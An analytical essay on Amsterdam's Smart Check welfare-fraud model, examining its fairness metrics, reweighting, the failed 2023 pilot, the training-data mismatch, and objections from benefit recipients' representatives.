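The city chose the false positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of their whole group) as its fairness metric. It reasoned that a wrongful investigation is a burden that different groups should bear equally. The city also considered the false discovery rate, but thought using it would put too much emphasis on the efficiency of the predictions and too little on their effect on vulnerable groups.

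### Who was worse off under the first model

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Metric | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

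The model was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants, and more likely to flag them without cause. But among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to have done nothing wrong. An official could have defended the model by quoting only this last measure, the false discovery rate, and arguing that the model did not treat non-Dutch applicants unfairly. The city seems unlikely to have engaged in fairness hacking, because it judged its model by a metric that the model failed.

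Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of that group that did not need investigation, about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch. So out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, roughly 600 needed investigation. The model correctly flagged 354 of them and wrongly flagged 177 of the other 400. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, about 470 needed investigation. The model correctly flagged 209 of them and wrongly flagged 137 of the other 530.

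The journalists define the false positive share correctly but sometimes call it the false positive rate, which is a different measure. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one when judged by the share, and 70% more likely when judged by the rate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, it would have satisfied its metric, but the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. Someone who thinks the burden should fall equally on honest applicants would prefer the rate.

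The two metrics diverge this much only because around half the applications in these data needed investigation. If the true figures were 8% in one group and 6% in the other, equal false positive shares of 10% would mean false positive rates of 10.9% and 10.6%. The share was also a reasonable choice for a city that rarely investigates anyone it does not suspect, because measuring it requires only the size of each group and the results for the people investigated. To calculate the rate, the city would also have to know how many of the people it left alone had submitted a correct application.

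Lighthouse Reports also overstates the conflict between metrics. It writes that if the groups' true rates differ, reducing bias as measured by the false positive rate will "invariably" increase it as measured by the false discovery rate, statistical parity or both. The impossibility results allow all three gaps to shrink at once. Suppose a better model flagged 300 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, 100 of them wrongly, and each group's true rate did not change. The groups would then have equal flag rates and equal false discovery rates, and their false positive rates would differ only because their true rates differ.

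| Metric | Gap under the first model | Gap under the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 5.9 points |

The city's own metric, the false positive share, was also compatible with the other two that this model equalises. It is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so if those two are equal across groups, it must be too. The better model would need to be right about flagged Dutch applicants more often than the first one was. The city might not have had the data to achieve that, but it is mathematically possible.

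### Reweighting the training data

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

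The city tried to correct the model by reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 50 needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. These weights make the two groups look the same:

| | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigation | 50 | 1.1 | 55 |
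| Western, did not | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 60 | about 0.92 | 55 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.125 | 45 |

The numbers are invented, but the city changed the weights in these directions. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat a feature as suspicious merely because it is common among non-Western applicants. This can work even if nationality is not an input to the model.

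After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The non-Dutch rate was already lower, so the gap would be expected to grow if the model now needed stronger evidence to flag a non-Dutch applicant. The city did not try to correct the gaps for other groups. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that difference.

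### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations went up, and the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

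Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a different account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced the number of false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It gives no figures. The journalists' account is more credible on the number of investigations because it uses totals that the city itself calculated. Both accounts could be right about bias, because a gap can appear in a pilot without being large enough to rule out chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women, a gap of 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3 points. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points and the margin about 4, so chance would be a less likely explanation.

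Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about another year to improve it. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024 to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

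### Why the model behaved differently in practice

More than half of the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The training data came from past investigations, so they covered people who were already under suspicion. The model learned to tell justified suspicions from unjustified ones, and the city then used it on everyone who applied.

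This could make its scores far too high. Suppose that half the training cases needed investigation, that 7% of real applications do, and that the features are otherwise equally informative in both settings. To correct a score of 0.56, we convert it to odds and multiply by the odds that a real application needs investigation:

0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.096

At odds of 0.096, an applicant at the cut-off would have about a 9% chance of needing investigation, not 56%. For the cut-off to match a real chance of 56%, the city would have had to raise it to about 0.94. The actual distortion was probably smaller, because investigations in the pilot were justified about as often as those caseworkers had ordered. The 7% also measures how many people caseworkers flagged, which may differ from how many they should have flagged. Still, a cut-off that was too low explains the extra investigations well, and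 Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it.

The journalists find the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The cut-off may have contributed to that too, because moving it can change which group is wrongly flagged more often. For example, suppose that among 100 women and 100 men who do not need investigation, 20 women and 12 men score between 0.56 and 0.7, and 4 women and 8 men score higher. A cut-off of 0.56 would wrongly flag 24 women and 20 men, while a cut-off of 0.7 would wrongly flag 4 women and 8 men.

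Reweighting may also have overcorrected. The city set the weights using a sample of suspects, and a correction that was right for them could be too large for ordinary applicants, whose features may relate differently to nationality. That would explain the result for Dutch nationals better than the result for women, since the weights did not account for sex.

Another possible cause is how investigators judged the cases. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and a flag counts as a false positive only if an investigator finds no reason for it. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, both the caseworkers and the model would appear to wrongly flag these groups more often, as they did in the caseworker test and the pilot. It is impossible to tell from each group's totals whether this happened. The city could find out by having two investigators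 independently judge the same files with names and nationalities removed.

The change in the mix of cases is the best-supported of these explanations, because the people in the training data clearly differed from the applicants. This change would have caused trouble under any fairness metric, so the failed pilot is little evidence against the metric the city chose.

### What recipients' representatives objected to

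In autumn 2021, city staff presented their plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives that advised the city until 2024. The members heard about the model's purpose, its data and the test for bias. After two more meetings, in March 2022, they advised the city to stop.

They gave three main reasons, according to Openresearch.amsterdam. The model used features such as year of birth, and they considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a few irregularities. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent, and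 the city would have run the data of more than 1,500 other people through the model to look for them.

None of these objections concerned the false positive share. The complaint about age was about which features the model should use, like the rules many participants wrote in the credit study, and the city responded by removing age and other variables. The other two complaints were about the project itself, and no choice of metric could have resolved them. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said the council had wanted to know whether the model would be to her "advantage or disadvantage". The metric could not settle that question, because the share of wrongful investigations can be equal across groups while their total number rises.

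De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That explanation does not answer the council's argument about proportionality. The council also distrusted caseworkers, and when van der Vliet heard that they were biased too, she replied that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with constant demands for paperwork, officials' suspicion of recipients, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living.

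Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected to the premise. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or those in certain postcodes. Shortly before the pilot ended, he recommended that the city stop using the model because its demonstrated benefit did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He later suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. It would use similar data for the opposite purpose, and the city could not have discovered it by comparing fairness metrics.

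Elected politicians had little more influence at the start. City council members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin the pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She thought the city's many protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Similarly, Meuwese and colleagues found that the public documentation explained the choice of features but not why the city wanted machine-learning profiling or why it had not considered simpler rules.

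### Which steps worked

The city's aims were specific enough to expose a failure. It had promised fewer investigations, so nobody could call a rise in investigations a success just because the burden was equal.

The aim of avoiding bias was less well defined. "Vulnerable groups" could include parents, but the city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children, and the journalists found that gap. The city also ended the project because it could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which no pilot could do. Even with 16,000 applicants instead of 1,600, the margin of error in the first example would be about one percentage point. Before the pilot, the city could have named the groups, set the largest gap it would accept for each, and calculated how many applicants it needed to detect a gap of that size.

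The city was more successful at choosing a metric than at turning "needs investigation" into something a model could predict. The metric followed from a harm that officials could describe to anyone, and it revealed a problem in the first model that the false discovery rate would have obscured. But the labels were subjective and came from an unrepresentative group of people, and a fairness metric calculated from them reflects those faults.

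Consultation improved the list of features but did not affect whether the project went ahead. The Participation Council could only advise the city to stop, and the city carried on for another 20 months. If the city had first compared Smart Check with simpler ways to reduce needless investigations, it would have had to answer the council's main objection before it spent most of the money.

If the journalists are right that the model increased investigations without finding problems more often, the city was justified in stopping the pilot, because the model failed regardless of bias. If the city's more favourable account is right, the decision is harder to defend, because applicants went back to caseworkers whose mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a choice to accept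 bias. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register was revised in September 2025, two years after the pilot, and still described the model as fairer and more accurate than staff.

A random sample of applications would help the city judge both its caseworkers and any later model. Meuwese and two colleagues, who all have roles at the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, describe its advice on Rotterdam, which favours combining profiling with random samples. They think the advice also applies to Amsterdam. If investigators checked 500 random applications and 7% had problems, the city would know the true share to within about two percentage points. Comparing groups would take a much larger sample, and most of the people in it would have done nothing wrong. The city could limit the harm by checking their files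 without consequences for them, as it did when it first tested Smart Check.
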